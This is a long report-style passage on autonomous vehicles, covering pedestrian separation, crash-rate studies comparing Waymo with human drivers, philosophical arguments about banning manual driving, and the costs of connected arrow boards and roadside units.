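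Voters rejected the proposal, but it alarmed the car industry. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the country only because car makers lobbied for it, largely to prevent strict speed limits. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and campaigners used the word to shame people who crossed where they pleased. Los Angeles adopted a strict ordinance in 1925 that other cities copied.

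This history supports Ng's claim that people adapt to new vehicles, but companies that wanted to sell cars pressured them to do so. The rules also didn't make American streets safe. In recent years, more than 7,000 pedestrians a year have died on US roads, many of them while crossing wide, fast roads with few crosswalks.

Germany is a more encouraging example for supporters of public education. Pedestrian deaths there fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Maya Pindeus, whose start-up modelled pedestrian behaviour for AV developers, partly credited awareness campaigns. Cars, speed limits and emergency medicine also changed over that period, so the campaigns' share of the decline is unknown.

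Some American governments have since relaxed the old rules. Since 2023, police in California can stop someone for jaywalking only if the person is in immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised crossing outside a crosswalk in 2024. Supporters of both changes argued that police had enforced the rules disproportionately against Black and Latino residents. Stricter rules to help AVs would have to reverse this trend in California and New York, which have some of the largest potential robotaxi markets.

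### Bridges, underpasses and guard rails

A footbridge can prevent crashes if people use it. After Tokyo built footbridges at 31 places in the 1960s, crashes involving people crossing within 200 metres of them fell by about 85 per cent, while other crashes nearby rose by about 23 per cent. The comparison covered only six months before and after, but the fall in crossing crashes is too large to dismiss.

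Whether people use a bridge depends mainly on how long it takes to cross. In 1965, the British researchers Moore and Older found that about 70 per cent of people used a bridge if it was as quick as crossing the road, but hardly anyone did if it took 50 per cent longer. A bridge 5.5 metres high needs about 66 metres of ramp on each side at a gradient of 1 in 12, so a wheelchair user travels nearly 150 metres to cross a 15-metre road. Stairs are shorter, but many people can't climb them.

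Millard-Ball's inequality suggests that AVs would lead even more people to avoid footbridges. People accept the detour partly because they fear the traffic below. If the cars always yielded, more people would cross underneath, and the city would have to add a fence to keep the bridge in use. Millard-Ball warned that forcing people into tunnels could discourage walking altogether.

Several cities have removed footbridges and underpasses. Birmingham, in England, replaced pedestrian subways around its centre with street-level crossings because the old ring road and its underpasses had cut the centre off from surrounding districts. Mexico City has also replaced some footbridges with street-level crossings.

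London removed guard rails from many junctions. The rails made people walk farther, could trap cyclists against a turning lorry, and left people who crossed elsewhere stuck on the road side. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, compared 70 sites before and after removal and found that collisions that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian fell from 43 to 19. Such collisions were also falling elsewhere in London, so removing the rails may not have caused the improvement. Still, the figures suggest that the rails were not preventing many injuries.

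### Woven City

Toyota planned Woven City, its test town near Mount Fuji, to keep pedestrians apart from automated vehicles. The town opened in September 2025 on the site of a closed car factory. The plan has one type of street for automated vehicles, one that pedestrians share with slower personal vehicles such as scooters, and one for pedestrians only. An underground network carries goods.

This arrangement makes driving simpler for each vehicle. An automated shuttle on its own street rarely has to predict what a pedestrian will do between junctions, and a delivery robot underground encounters almost nobody. The shuttle still has to handle pedestrians where the streets cross.

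The town is a poor guide to what an existing city could do. Toyota owned all the land and could lay out the streets before anyone moved in. The first phase was for only about 300 residents, mostly Toyota employees and their families, who had chosen to take part in an experiment. In an established city, a street reserved for AVs would have to take space from people who already use it to reach their homes and shops.

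### Where separation is worth having

The case for keeping people off the road is much stronger at higher speeds. In the table's scenario, a person steps out 15 metres ahead of an AV, which reacts after half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can on a dry road.

| Speed of the AV | Distance it needs to stop | Speed when it reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
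| 30 km/h | 9 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 32 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 63 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 99 km/h |

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's risk of death is about 10 per cent in an impact at 37 km/h and 90 per cent at 93 km/h. At 30 km/h an automated car can wait until a pedestrian steps into the road and still stop in time. At 100 km/h it would have to predict the step almost two seconds ahead, and no sensor can make that prediction reliable.

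On a city street, a lower speed limit gives an AV much of the benefit of a fence, while also protecting people from human drivers and leaving them free to cross where they need to. On a freeway, slowing traffic to 30 km/h would defeat the road's purpose, but few people need to walk there, so a barrier inconveniences few people. Wide urban roads with traffic at 60 or 70 km/h are harder, because people live and shop beside them. Frequent signal-controlled crossings would help an AV there by getting people to cross at places where it can slow down in advance, if the wait is short enough that people use them.

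Even on a freeway, an AV must be able to detect a person. Drivers get out after a breakdown, police officers walk between stopped cars, and road crews work a few metres from the traffic.

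## Restricting human-driven vehicles

Fences and crossings change where AVs meet pedestrians, but AVs still share the road with human drivers. Governments could charge people for driving themselves, forbid it at certain times or in certain places, or phase it out by no longer issuing licences. People often call all of these measures bans, but they differ greatly in how much easier they would make driving for an AV's computer.

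| Restriction | Effect on the AV's driving task | Other main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for driving manually | Small: fewer human drivers, but any car may still have one | Less traffic |
| Ban at set hours | Large during those hours, none outside them | Human drivers travel at other times |
| Ban within a zone | Large inside, though pedestrians and cyclists remain; none on the way there | Less traffic in the zone, perhaps more around it |
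| Ban on a whole road, such as a freeway | Largest, since few people walk there either | Human drivers move to other roads |
| End to new licences, or to sales of cars with steering wheels | Almost none for many years | Fewer crashes, if AVs are safer |

Exceptions to a ban on human driving can remove most of its benefit to AVs. If a zone admits ambulances, buses and delivery vans with human drivers, an AV there needs nearly the same prediction software as on an ordinary street, even if it meets only one such vehicle an hour.

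Limits on human driving would not have helped Waymo's cars recognise a closed ramp in Phoenix. They might have helped a little in the Bay Area, if the cars were avoiding human drivers when they entered the closed lanes.

### The premises of the safety argument

Most people who want to restrict human driving are more concerned about crashes than about making the AV's task easier. Their argument needs four premises:

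1. AVs crash less often per mile than the human drivers they would replace.
2. The difference holds on all the roads, and in all the weather, that the ban would cover.
3. People who may no longer drive can travel by AV instead, and the extra AV traffic does not cancel the gain.
4. The harm prevented justifies the loss of freedom, and no milder rule would prevent most of it.

The first premise has good support for one company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS result on injury crashes, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that AV companies had to report almost any contact, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have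 called the police, disregarding the cost of damaged sensors. Of 736 crashes from all AV companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that police would normally hear about | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer |
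| Side-on and angled collisions | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% fewer |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% fewer |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% more |

The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. The overall result is much more certain, with a plausible range of 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. The roboticist Hod Lipson told Jaffe (2016), in *Robots on the Road*, that governments should let AVs drive freely once they averaged 400,000 miles between collisions, which he said was twice the human figure. By Teoh's count, Waymo exceeds that threshold, averaging about 780,000 miles, compared with about 250,000 for human drivers.

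Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles to June 2026, and finds 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The company takes human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes thought to go unreported.

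Both studies find that Waymo's cars have about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although they use very different human rates, 1.49 crashes per million miles in Teoh's study and 3.77 in Waymo's. Waymo's study also gives a higher rate for its own cars, 0.67 against 0.28, partly because it counts minor injuries that Teoh and his colleagues thought nobody would have reported to the police. The choice of human rate matters more for single cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and his colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, but they compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense centre, so the figure probably understates their advantage.

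Much of the human-driven fleet is old, but insurance claims suggest that little of Waymo's safety advantage comes from having newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring AVs, summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest cars with driver assistance.

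The kinds of crash differ as well as the number. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort written crash reports from all the American AV companies that report to the federal regulator, and compared their mix of crashes with that of human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the risk in the left-turn example, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But this method can't show how often AVs crash, and Waymo accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. The other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

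### Where the crash data run out

All of these crash-rate comparisons exclude freeways. Teoh and colleagues found that 22 per cent of human drivers' reported crashes happened there, and Waymo did not run driverless cars on them in the years studied. Banning human driving on freeways would do most to simplify the AV's task, so the comparisons lack data for the roads where a ban would be most useful. California's regulator now considers Waymo's cars unfit for those roads. The second premise has other gaps. Waymo's figures come from cities with little snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that its cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

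Deaths are still too rare in Teoh's data to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time by chance.

Empty cars make injury figures harder to compare, because a crash involving one has fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh studied were empty. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. A crash that injures nobody because the car was empty is still better than one that injures someone, but the benefit is smaller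 if the empty trips are extra traffic. If AVs had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile but drove two miles for every human-driven mile they replaced, total crashes would fall by 36 per cent.

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard's philosophy paper *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), which Monash University (2018) later submitted to Australia's National Transport Commission, raises another problem for the first premise. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so an AV could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes between them, and ten of them have half the crashes. The other 90 average 0.56 crashes each. An AV with 30 per cent fewer crashes than the overall average would have 0.7, more than the careful majority. An AV with 68 per cent fewer would have 0.32, fewer than they do. These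 numbers are invented, but they suggest that Waymo's lead on city streets is large enough to overcome the objection.

### What AVs would gain from automated neighbours

Human drivers play a part in most of Waymo's remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the AV was not the main contributor in 54 of 64 crashes, and in 28 the AV was standing still. If a ban removed all 54, Waymo's rate would fall from 1.28 to 0.2 crashes per million miles. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because some of the 54 involved cyclists or pedestrians, and AVs can also hit each other, as two pairs of Cruise cars did in 2023. The companies also write the crash reports, and their wording may understate the AV's role.

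Sparrow and Howard argue that a ban could in theory save lives even before AVs are safer than people in mixed traffic. If human drivers had 4 crashes per million miles, and AVs had 5 among human drivers but only 2 among themselves, replacing all human drivers at once would halve the number of crashes. Sparrow and Howard concede that no government is likely to do this, partly because it could not find out beforehand how often AVs would crash among themselves.

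Automated neighbours could also coordinate. In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed replacing traffic lights with a computer that sells nothing and simply hands out time slots. It works in these steps:

1. An approaching car sends its size, speed, intended path and expected arrival time by radio.
2. The junction's computer divides the crossing area into a grid of small squares and simulates the car's path across it, noting which squares the car will occupy at each moment.
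3. If no other car has reserved any of those squares at those moments, the computer grants the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
4. A car without a reservation may not enter.

An AV turning left would receive a slot just before or after the oncoming car, with a margin for small timing errors, so it would no longer have to judge whether that car would slow down.

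In Dresner and Stone's simulations, giving cars time slots to cross a junction cut delay to between 1/200 and 1/300 of the delay at traffic lights, nearly as low as with a flyover. The difference can be this large because lights delay cars even when there is hardly any traffic. If a light is red for 30 seconds in every minute, half the cars arrive on red and wait an average of 15 seconds, so the average delay across all cars is 7.5 seconds. With time slots, almost every car could cross a quiet junction without slowing.

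Human drivers can't keep to a reserved time slot that lasts a fraction of a second. Dresner and Stone therefore kept traffic lights for them in a later version of the system, which also let AVs with a reservation cross on red. But the computer must then keep the whole path beyond a green light clear in case a human driver uses it. The table shows the chance that a group of ten approaching cars contains no human driver, if the cars arrive in random order.

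| Human drivers' share of traffic | Chance that all ten cars are AVs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 3% |

Close following has a similar weakness, because its benefit grows with the square of the AV share. In 2017 Guni Sharon and Stone reported that the earlier slot system hardly improved on ordinary traffic lights until about 90% of vehicles were automated. They proposed another system that gave AVs some advantage at much lower shares by using sensors to detect approaching human drivers.

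Pedestrians also have to cross the junction. Cars crossing a second apart leave no gap for them, so the computer would have to stop the cars at intervals, which would bring back part of the delay. Later researchers have proposed that cars bid against each other for slots, which would let richer passengers pay to go first. Sparrow and Howard note that none of these schemes can work unless manufacturers and governments agree on how the cars communicate.

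### Hoffman's case for prohibition

The technology industry's best-known argument for a ban is Reid Hoffman's 2015 essay. It opens with Elon Musk's remark that people might outlaw human driving because it was too dangerous, though Musk soon added that Tesla favoured letting people drive. Hoffman went further and proposed that cities make some streets or whole downtown areas driverless only. He thought ambitious places such as Detroit or Singapore would do this before San Francisco, although San Francisco could build housing on land no longer needed for parking.

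Hoffman's main reason for restricting human driving was the time it takes. He called driving "a fairly safe activity", but calculated that Americans spend about 5.3 billion hours a year at the wheel. His own figures of 101 minutes a day and 210 million drivers give a total nearer 130 billion. He also expected cars that follow each other closely to raise freeway capacity six to eight times. That would need gaps of about a quarter of a second between the fronts of successive cars, whereas a gap of 0.9 seconds would only allow capacity to double.

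He gave another reason to keep the period of mixed traffic short. Stanford research found that when a self-driving car handed back control, people took 10 seconds to drive even as well as a drunk driver and a minute to recover fully. This is a good reason to avoid cars that hand back control, but a weaker reason to ban human driving, because a robotaxi never hands control to its passenger.

Hoffman answered the objection that restricting human driving would limit liberty by pointing out that driving is already a privilege that requires a licence, and that AVs would give old and disabled people a freedom they lack. The blog post *When driverless cars take over* replied that he took for granted the zoning and street rules that force most Americans to travel by car. A city could reduce crashes and free up land used for parking by making buses, walking and cycling practical, without waiting for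 AVs.

### Whether driving could become wrong

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard make a narrower case than Hoffman's, because theirs concerns the danger that drivers pose to other people. They argue that selling AVs is unethical while AVs are more dangerous than human drivers, and that driving oneself should be illegal once AVs pose less risk to others. They compare a person who drives after that point to a "drunk robot", a machine that drives worse than it needs to.

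Sparrow and Howard expect the move away from human driving to start in the courts. Somebody injured by a driver who had switched off a safer automated system could sue for negligence, and a manufacturer could face claims for offering manual control at all. Insurance would become more expensive for people who wanted to drive. Sparrow and Howard expect the first laws either to require that new cars have no manual controls or to ban manual driving in cars that can drive themselves. Owners of older cars could keep driving them for a time.

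In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) also compare human driving to drunk driving. They liken restricting it to compulsory vaccination, which also limits personal choice to protect others, and would ban making, selling and buying new conventional cars. The law professor Michael Dorf, in Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), treats the matter as ordinary safety regulation. He points out that few cars had indicator lights before the 1940s, and that nobody now thinks drivers should be free to do without them.

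In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) argue that even a single sober trip by a human driver is dangerous enough to need a justification. In their view, people accept such risks only if they get something in return, and today they get to use cars too. Once AVs provide the same mobility with less danger, that exchange looks much worse for everyone outside the human-driven car. Müller and Gogoll would exclude human-driven cars from regular traffic, but they look for a way to let enthusiasts keep driving.

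Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, gives the most developed reply. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which he reads as saying that a state may forbid an act only if it violates somebody's rights. People have a right against significant unnecessary risks but not against tiny ones, or nobody could go jogging on a pavement. Someone who drives purely for pleasure instead of staying at home adds the whole risk of driving, while someone who drives to work instead of taking an AV adds only the difference between the risk of driving and the risk of using the AV, which is smaller. Hardly anyone thinks the pleasure drive violates other people's rights, so Ratoff concludes that the drive to work cannot do so either.

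At Teoh's crash rates, a ten-mile pleasure drive adds about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a crash reported to police, and driving ten miles to work instead of taking a Waymo adds about a 1 in 36,000 chance. Ratoff greatly overstates the risk of death from driving. He gives one death per 1.08 million miles, but the 2014 totals he quotes work out to one per 93 million or so, which strengthens his case.

Ratoff must also explain why the state may still forbid drunk driving, and he replies that it adds much more risk. Whether it does depends on the measure. A large federal study published in 2015 found that drivers at 0.08 per cent blood alcohol, the limit in most American states, were about four times as likely to crash as sober ones. Human drivers crash about 3.2 times as often as Waymo's cars, so the ratios are close and the "drunk robot" comparison is fair. But drunk driving adds about 12 crashes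 per million miles to the ordinary human rate, while driving instead of riding in a Waymo adds about 2.8. By that measure Ratoff is right that they differ. A legislator may still find that sober driving does more total harm than drunk driving because there is so much more of it, but Ratoff would not accept that total as a reason for coercion.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids take a middle position in *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2018). They note that mixed traffic is risky because AVs follow the rules strictly while people drive more flexibly. They argue that if AVs become much safer, people may acquire a duty either to use one or to take extra precautions when they drive. For example, a driver could accept a device that keeps the car within the speed limit, or one that prevents it from starting if they have been drinking.

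This option casts doubt on the fourth premise. If such devices prevented most of the crashes that a ban would prevent, a ban would be hard to justify. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that the public has never demanded compulsory speed limiters, which would also save many lives. They think AVs will be more popular because they free people from the chore of driving, whereas limiters only restrict drivers. That may explain why people would buy AVs, but it does not show that they would vote to ban human driving.

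Udo di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, has said that people should be able to decide for themselves whether to give up control of the car. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) takes the remark from an interview with Volkswagen, which has a commercial interest in human driving. His remark is a lawyer's opinion, and no court has ruled on the point.

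### Access, privacy and breakdowns

The third premise is that a person who is no longer allowed to drive can get an affordable AV. Robotaxis operate only in parts of some cities, so someone who drives a paid-off old car to a night shift in a small town has no such service. A national ban would therefore have to include exemptions or wait until AVs reach every road where people live. A ban in one well-served district would avoid most of this problem, except for people who have to drive in from outside.

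Privacy would be harder to protect if human driving were banned, because passengers who object to how a company tracks or routes them could no longer choose to drive themselves. Hoffman conceded that AVs could record every journey, and that passengers could not avoid this the way they can leave a phone at home, because the car has to know the destination. He wanted public rules on what companies and the police could do with the records. He also warned that a company might send favoured customers along fast streets and others along slow ones.

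Passengers also need another way to travel when an automated fleet fails. As Sparrow and Howard point out, all cars with the same software effectively have the same driver. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, passengers could travel in other cars because people still drove them. In a city without human drivers, a regulator who found a dangerous fault would have to choose between leaving the faulty cars on the road and stopping most traffic. The power cut of December 2025 suggests that a fleet could also fail during an evacuation, when many people want to leave at once. Having several independent AV companies or a reserve of human drivers would reduce this risk, but people who never drive soon lose the skill.

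### How long it would take to replace the cars

If every new car were automated from tomorrow, and owners replaced one fifteenth of the fleet each year, the last human-driven car would disappear after 15 years. Americans replace their vehicles more slowly. According to the data company S&P Global Mobility, the United States had about 289 million cars and light trucks in 2025, with an average age of 12.8 years, and scrapped roughly 4.5 per cent of them a year.

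The result also depends on which cars people scrap. If they always scrapped the oldest, the change would take 22 years. If every car were equally likely to be scrapped, people would scrap some new AVs, and a dwindling number of human-driven cars would remain for a long time. The table assumes the fleet stays the same size.

| Years after all new cars are automated | Human-driven share: one fifteenth replaced a year | 4.5% a year, oldest first | 4.5% a year, at random |
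|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 78% | 79% |
| 10 | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| 15 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Real fleets fall between the last two columns, since old cars are more likely to be scrapped but crashes also destroy new ones. People drive new cars more than old ones, so automated cars' share of traffic would grow somewhat faster than their share of the fleet. Even so, unless a ban removed them sooner, human drivers would take at least 20 years to fall to a tenth of the fleet, as Dresner and Stone's junctions require. Hoffman also estimated about 20 years, based on some 2 billion cars in the world and production of 100 million a year. Lipson expected the change to begin around 2026 and finish by 2065.

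Nearly all new cars still have a steering wheel, so the count has not started. The 4,488 Waymo cars in the November recall make up less than 0.002 per cent of American cars. Ending new licences would be even slower, because someone who gets a licence at 17 may still be driving at 80. The last human drivers would leave the road more than 60 years after the rule began.

A district could restrict human-driven vehicles before most cars nationwide are automated. Lipson suggested that New York might require all cars in Manhattan to be automated while people elsewhere kept driving. The district would need only enough AVs for its own traffic, which a robotaxi company could supply in a few years.

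### Market Street and the laws so far

Part of Market Street in downtown San Francisco resembles such a zone at first sight. The city closed it to private cars in January 2020. In early counts, buses ran about 6 per cent faster on average and cycling rose by a quarter, but the pandemic emptied the area within weeks, so later figures are hard to interpret. In August 2025 the city let Waymo pick up and set down passengers there at certain places and hours.

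However, the rule restricts private cars, and people still drive buses, taxis and delivery vans on the street. The city also admitted Uber's and Lyft's premium cars on the same day as Waymo's. An AV there meets fewer cars and more bicycles than on the streets nearby, where Waymo was already operating. Market Street is evidence that closing a street to private cars can speed up buses, but it provides no evidence about AVs on a street without human drivers.

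In January 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area, so that driverless cars could operate freely, no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He did not expect most American cities to do this in most of their downtowns before 2045. Neither date had arrived by his annual review in January 2026. He was too cautious about the cars themselves. He expected no robotaxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited part of a major American city. Waymo already offers something close to that, though this has not yet led to earlier bans.

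Public opinion is one likely reason. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to. The question was about riding in AVs, not banning human driving, but people who are afraid to ride in an AV are unlikely to support a law that makes AVs the only cars they can use.

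Lawmakers have mostly tried to restrict AVs rather than human-driven vehicles. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy automated trucks, and the governor vetoed both. In 2025 Boston's city council considered requiring one in every AV. Such rules would remove most of a robotaxi company's reason to operate, since it would be paying for a driver as well as the sensors and software.

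## Costs and political feasibility

A contractor in Iowa pays about two dollars a day extra for an arrow board that transmits its position, while a mile of new freeway lane costs several million dollars. Feasibility depends on more than price, because some changes also need the consent of people who would be worse off under them.

### What each change costs

Spain approved its first connected cones only in mid-2026, so American arrow boards, which agencies and contractors have rented for years, are a better guide to the price of a device that reports a closure. ATSSA (2024), a trade association for the road-safety equipment industry, puts Iowa's extra rent at about $1.85 a day per board, or $675 a year. ATSSA wants more agencies to adopt the boards, but USDOT's *Minnesota DOT Uses Connected Arrow Boards to Improve Traveler Information* (2021) gives a similar figure of $60 a month per board,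 about $2 a day, for a pilot with 20 boards.

The electronics add only a few hundred dollars to the price of a board, according to the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025). Spread over five years, that is perhaps $100 a year, so most of the rent must pay for the mobile connection, the supplier's server and upkeep.

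Minnesota put the cost of its pilot at $16,560 a year, but that figure may understate staff time. It includes $1,200 a year for maintenance, listed as one hour per board per month. That comes to 240 hours a year, which would cost $14,400 at the $60 an hour implied by the other entries. Unless the state meant one hour per board per year, the true total was $29,760 a year, or $124 a month per board instead of $69.

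Roadside units cost more, mainly because of their running costs. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025) lists Tennessee's estimates of $3,000 to $5,000 for a unit with integration and another $1,000 to $1,500 for a mobile connection. The state also pays $30 to $40 a month for security certificates and $50 to $200 a month for management software. Over ten years, those fees total between $9,600 and $28,800. A fibre connection, if the site needs one, costs $20,000 or more. For a single junction in Maryland, USDOT (2023) reports about $50,000 for a unit with sensors, installation and a year's maintenance.

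Kentucky received a federal grant of $100,000 to build its feed of road closures. According to the National Academies, staff met once or twice a week to go through every entry in the WZDx format and work out which office held the data. The state expected the software for formatting the data to take less than a week. Most of the money went on finding the data, so a state with scattered records should expect to pay more than one that keeps them in one place.

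Changes to the road itself cost far more. In its press release *I-94 ramp reopens as US-131 project in Kalamazoo nears completion* (2026), Michigan's transport department put the cost of one extra lane in one direction, between two junctions roughly two miles apart, at $13.4 million. That is about $7 million a mile, or $4 million a kilometre. A lane behind barriers would cost more, especially where it needed wider bridges. A 2013 review by the University of North Carolina's Highway Safety Research Center found that footbridges cost roughly $1.1 million to $5.4 million each.

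An existing lane is comparatively cheap to mark with paint and signs but expensive to equip with sensors. The developer Cavnue (2024) cited tens of millions of dollars in private investment for its planned 39-mile corridor on Interstate 94 in Michigan. Even $20 million would be about $500,000 a mile for both directions.

The table compares costs over ten years. The prices date from different years and are not adjusted for inflation.

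| Change | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| One connected arrow board, extra rent only | $6,750 |
| One roadside unit on the mobile network | $13,600 to $35,300, plus mobile data |
| One roadside unit on fibre | $32,600 to $53,800 or more |
| One state's closure feed | $100,000 to build, plus upkeep |
| One mile of existing freeway with a sensor-equipped lane each way | $500,000 or more, plus upkeep |
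| One footbridge | $1.1 million to $5.4 million, plus upkeep |
| One mile of new freeway lane, one direction | About $7 million, plus upkeep |

A single work zone can also be expensive. USDOT (2026) reports that renting equipment for a 45-month project in Honolulu, including eight message signs, a number-plate reader and 15 sensors, cost $400,000. That is nearly $8,900 a month, as much as the extra rent on about 160 of Iowa's arrow boards. The Honolulu equipment did much more than report a location, but an AV needs little of it to learn that a lane is closed.

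### One state's arrow boards and one corridor

The yearly cost of connected equipment in a state's work zones is roughly:

work zones in use at once × devices per zone × (price ÷ years of life + yearly service fees)

Iowa is a good example because it already requires connected boards on state roads. The Institute for Transportation reports that the state had between 90 and 130 of them at a time. If 130 work zones had one board each, the extra rent of $675 per board per year, which covers both terms in the brackets, would come to about $88,000 a year. An hour of staff time per board per month, at Minnesota's rate, would add $94,000, for a total of about $182,000 a year.

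This total probably overstates the cost of the boards themselves, since some of the 130 will be switched off in a depot on any given day. But it leaves out the time traffic operators spend linking boards to planned closures. Iowa had assumed that contractors would supply each board's identity number, but in practice they do not. The boards also do not cover work on undivided roads or jobs that leave every lane open. Putting ten connected devices in each zone, at the same cost per device, would cost Iowa about $1.8 million a year.

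The smallest plausible budget for the Interstate 94 corridor, $20 million, would pay for Iowa's 130 arrow boards for about 110 years. Adding a lane in each direction over the same 39 miles would cost about $520 million at the price of the lane in Kalamazoo. The corridor would do things that arrow boards cannot, such as detecting a broken-down car within seconds, but only on one stretch of freeway, while the boards cover a whole state.

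Reserving an existing lane for automated cars avoids the cost of building a new one, but it delays human drivers, and budgets don't include their lost time. As an invented example, if a reserved lane delayed 4,000 human drivers an hour by three minutes each, for four busy hours on 250 days a year, they would lose 200,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $4 million.

Better software has a different kind of cost because, once a company has developed it, the company can copy it to each new car for almost nothing and use it on any road where the car performs well, although it still has to test the car in new places. If a company spent $50 million developing software to detect closed lanes, the cost would be about $11,000 a car across the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall, or $500 a car across 100,000 cars.

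A road authority has to buy equipment for each road it equips. USDOT's *The Cost To Implement a Roadside Unit (RSU) Network* (2023) estimates $20,000 to $52,000 a kilometre for roadside units placed one kilometre apart. The American Interstate system is about 78,000 kilometres long, so covering it would cost between $1.6 billion and $4.1 billion, and the equipment would eventually need replacing. These costs are the economic basis for Templeton's rule against relying on changed roads. The rule applies less strongly to closure data, because a state pays for one feed that every car on its roads can use.

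### Who pays and who gains

Road agencies and their contractors would pay for most of these changes, while AV companies' cars would need less help and could drive in more places. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should subsidise companies such as Waymo. Closure warnings are the easiest to defend against that objection, because they also help people who will never ride in a robotaxi.

In 2020 about 857 people died in American work-zone crashes, according to the National Academies. Of these, 117 were highway workers, and most of the others were drivers and passengers. Human drivers can already receive work-zone warnings on their phones. The Institute for Transportation describes a study in New York state in which connected equipment sent 7,626 reports to navigation companies over about three years, which produced an estimated 165,000 alerts to drivers. The study did not count how many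 drivers slowed down, so it is stronger evidence that the warnings can reach people than that they prevent crashes.

The warnings would be worth the money even if they prevented few crashes. The US transport department values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so Iowa's $182,000 a year would pay for itself if the boards prevented one death about every 70 years, even if they prevented no injuries or delays. A reserved lane or a dense network of roadside radios would have to prevent many more deaths to justify its cost.

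Costs and benefits also fall on different departments within the same agency. The National Academies found that traffic managers gain most from connected equipment, but the money often comes from road maintenance budgets. Maintenance managers may see the equipment only as more devices to charge and repair.

The transport commission for southern Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, drafted a specification that called for many types of device in each work zone, including cameras, traffic counters and speed sensors. Each device had to report its position to within 3 metres. The commission hoped to make the specification compulsory throughout the region but met resistance, and by 2022 contractors had used a full set of the equipment in only a few places.

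Iowa started with five arrow boards in 2019. It required them for lane closures on Interstates in 2021 and on all state highways a year later. Under the Iowa DOT specification, each board must report its position to within about 15 feet and must report a change within two minutes when the crew changes the arrow. Crews need no training. Iowa got less information from each work zone than Nevada wanted, but it got information from far more work zones.

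AV companies could pay for whatever only they need. An agency might publish road closures for free but charge robotaxi operators for a detailed survey of a temporary road layout. This would be simpler than dividing the cost of a warning that every driver can use.

### Why agencies and car makers wait for each other

Direct radio works only if the roadside has a transmitter and the car has a receiver. If a tenth of work zones have transmitters, a tenth of cars have receivers, and equipped cars are no more likely than others to pass equipped work zones, a car can receive a work zone's message in one encounter out of a hundred. Doubling the transmitters would raise this to two in a hundred, but an agency has little reason to do so until more cars have receivers, and car makers have little reason to add receivers until more roads have transmitters.

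Tennessee estimates that a unit for a car costs $2,000 to $3,000, plus $10 a month for certificates. Few private buyers would pay that to receive an occasional warning. Robotaxi companies could more easily afford the units. Waymo, for example, could equip all 4,488 of its recalled cars for $9 million to $13.5 million. But its cars would receive few messages in most places, and they already have a mobile connection that can carry closure data.

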